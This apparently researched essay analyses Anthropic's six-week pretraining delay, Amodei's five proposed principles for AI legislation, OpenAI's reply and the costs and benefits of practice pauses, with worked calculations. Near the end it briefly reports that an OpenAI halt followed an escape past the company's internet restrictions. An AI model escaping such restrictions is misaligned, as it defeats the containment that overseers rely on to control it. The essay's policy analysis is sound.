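News reports on 30 November disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training. Ortutay is right, since Amodei wrote in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The later start will probably delay that model's release too, but Anthropic did not withdraw any models already on the market.

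Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Smaller research projects continued, and more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

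Until February, Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell short of the standard it had set for the next model. In effect, it did the same here, but this time it chose the standard and the length of the delay itself, and it could have kept training without breaking a promise.

Anthropic's delay is more impressive as an act of caution because no incident prompted it, but that also makes it less useful as a warning. Rivals could search their own systems for breaches like the ones OpenAI described, but they learned from Anthropic's delay only that the company wanted to be more careful.

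Some people doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a false public claim like this would invite a whistleblower. METR's evaluators might be able to settle the question by comparing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision with how it used its chips afterwards. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". If the delay is genuine, it is some evidence against that.

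Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's *AI* (2026). One morning's price cannot show how much of the rise was due to the delay. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's expectation in February that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look foolish, though he was writing about a full pause, and this was a much smaller step in a year when several rivals had also said they were worried.

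### The law Amodei wants

The essay also sets out five principles for American legislation. The table combines Amodei's summary with the passages from the essay quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Ortutay and Lifland, 2026).

| Principle | What a company would have to do | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Not by itself |
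| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or a tester that the agency licenses | Yes, if the government finds the risk unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | No |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | No, but it would slow the next one |
| Pacing | Improve safety and security before a model passes certain levels of capability | Yes |

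Amodei does not want these rules to replace state laws or to protect companies from lawsuits. States could be stricter in most areas, and a company that followed every federal rule could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points in a mostly critical review, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. An invented example shows how it would work. Suppose that a company can build its next model in 90 days with help from its newest AI, or in 120 days with help from the one before. During a 14-day wait it uses the older AI and does 14/120 of the work. It does the rest at the faster rate, and takes

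14 + (1 − 14/120) × 90 = 93.5 days.

The 14-day wait therefore delays the model by 3.5 days, a quarter of the wait's length, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 15 days. If the older AI were much less useful, so that building the model with it took 360 days, a 14-day wait would delay the model by 10.5 days. So a waiting period slows a company more as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

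Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and used its forecasting model to estimate how long such measures would delay two milestones. Each figure is the median of a wide range, and Lifland assumed that the company would apply the wait to every improved AI model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
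|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's model predicts that the six-week pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because pretraining is only one source of progress and the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

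Lifland supports the first three principles but doubts the fifth. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to train requires a science of risk assessment that does not yet exist, so Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research. Lifland also thinks Amodei is wrong to call a pause undesirable. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused a deal, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

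### Did anyone slow down in return?

OpenAI answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed a cap that the industry would raise as it grew more confident in its safety methods. Companies would also have to show that they had suitable safeguards each time their models crossed a capability threshold.

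The proposal is vaguer than Amodei's. 凤凰网 notes that it gives no role to government and does not explain who would enforce the cap. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from reasoning step by step.

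OpenAI did not offer to delay anything. It pointed to its September halt, which it said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but that halt came two months before Anthropic disclosed its delay and followed security failures at OpenAI. OpenAI's essay may not have been a reaction to the delay either, because it came out only hours after Amodei's, and OpenAI had probably started writing it earlier. Altman has also taken employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, but getting every frontier developer to agree on one will be hard, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

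Anthropic had gone a little way towards accepting Sacks's September dare, and its rivals had a chance to follow. Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not appear to have announced any delay by 5 December, but five days is too short to judge them, and a company can slow down without telling anyone. OpenAI was still explaining its September halt at the end of November.

Washington did not respond with a limit on training either, and the deadlines the White House agreed with six companies on 3 December do not include one. Lotz expects more pressure for restrictions once the balance of power in Washington shifts, but a new Congress would be responding to a year of alarming incidents as well as to Anthropic's example.

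Amodei has a theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", of why rivals would follow a good example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in those practices.

Events in 2026 support Amodei's Race to the Top argument for practices that require little sacrifice. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced it, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). By mid-November OpenAI had agreements with four outside groups, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes. Embedded evaluators take away some of a company's privacy, but a training delay may make it fall behind its competitors, and a reputation for caution would have to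 attract many talented researchers to make up for that. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic encourages others to compete by competing to build superintelligence itself. Amodei concedes that leading companies speed up the whole field, and says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that OpenAI's problems in the autumn had delayed it by about as long as Anthropic was now delaying itself. If so, neither company gained much on the other, which is roughly what a coordinated pause between them would have achieved. But neither could have counted on this coincidence, and developers who had no such problems could catch up with both.

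### Does practice make the next pause easier?

Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because the company will get practice at slowing down. A first pause raises questions a company may never have had to answer, such as who can order a stop, what engineers and chips should do in the meantime, and what has to be true before training resumes. Some of the work done during the first pause will also help in the next one, such as better protecting model weights and teaching staff to run the monitoring.

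Experience of one pause can also make people less willing to accept another. After 2020, governments knew far more about how to run a pandemic lockdown, but many of their citizens resented the idea. After an AI pause, the backlash would more likely come from employees and shareholders. If a rival overtook Anthropic during a pause and nobody was harmed, they would remember what the company had lost the next time Amodei proposed one.

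OpenAI has had the most practice at halting, with one halt in August and another in September. The second followed another escape past the company's internet restrictions, and could mean either that OpenAI had learned to stop quickly or that it had restarted too soon.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. It is 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he puts 6 to 12 months behind. But a company would lose that much only if it stopped making progress during the delay, and Anthropic does not stop. If Lifland is right that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably shortens Anthropic's lead by only a few days too.

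How much lead a practice pause uses up decides whether it is worthwhile. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company leads by three months and will one day need to pause for as long as its lead allows. Without practice it has a 30% chance of managing this, so it can expect 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 months of useful pause. Practice raises the chance to 50%. If the practice uses up a month and a half of lead, the company can expect

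0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 months,

which is worse than not practising. If it uses up only three days, or about 0.1 months, the company can expect

0.5 × 2.9 = 1.45 months.

With these numbers, practice is worthwhile as long as it reduces the lead by less than 1.2 months. Anthropic's delay therefore looks like sensible practice, even though the same estimate makes it look almost useless for slowing AI.

However, Anthropic's pause in November lacked the hardest part of the one Kwa imagines, in which the company has to stop while its lead disappears and its own staff argue that the model is probably safe. The company postponed one stage of training and continued its other research, and its share price rose. An extension in January would be a better test, since Anthropic would be stopping for longer than it had planned only because its safeguards were not ready.
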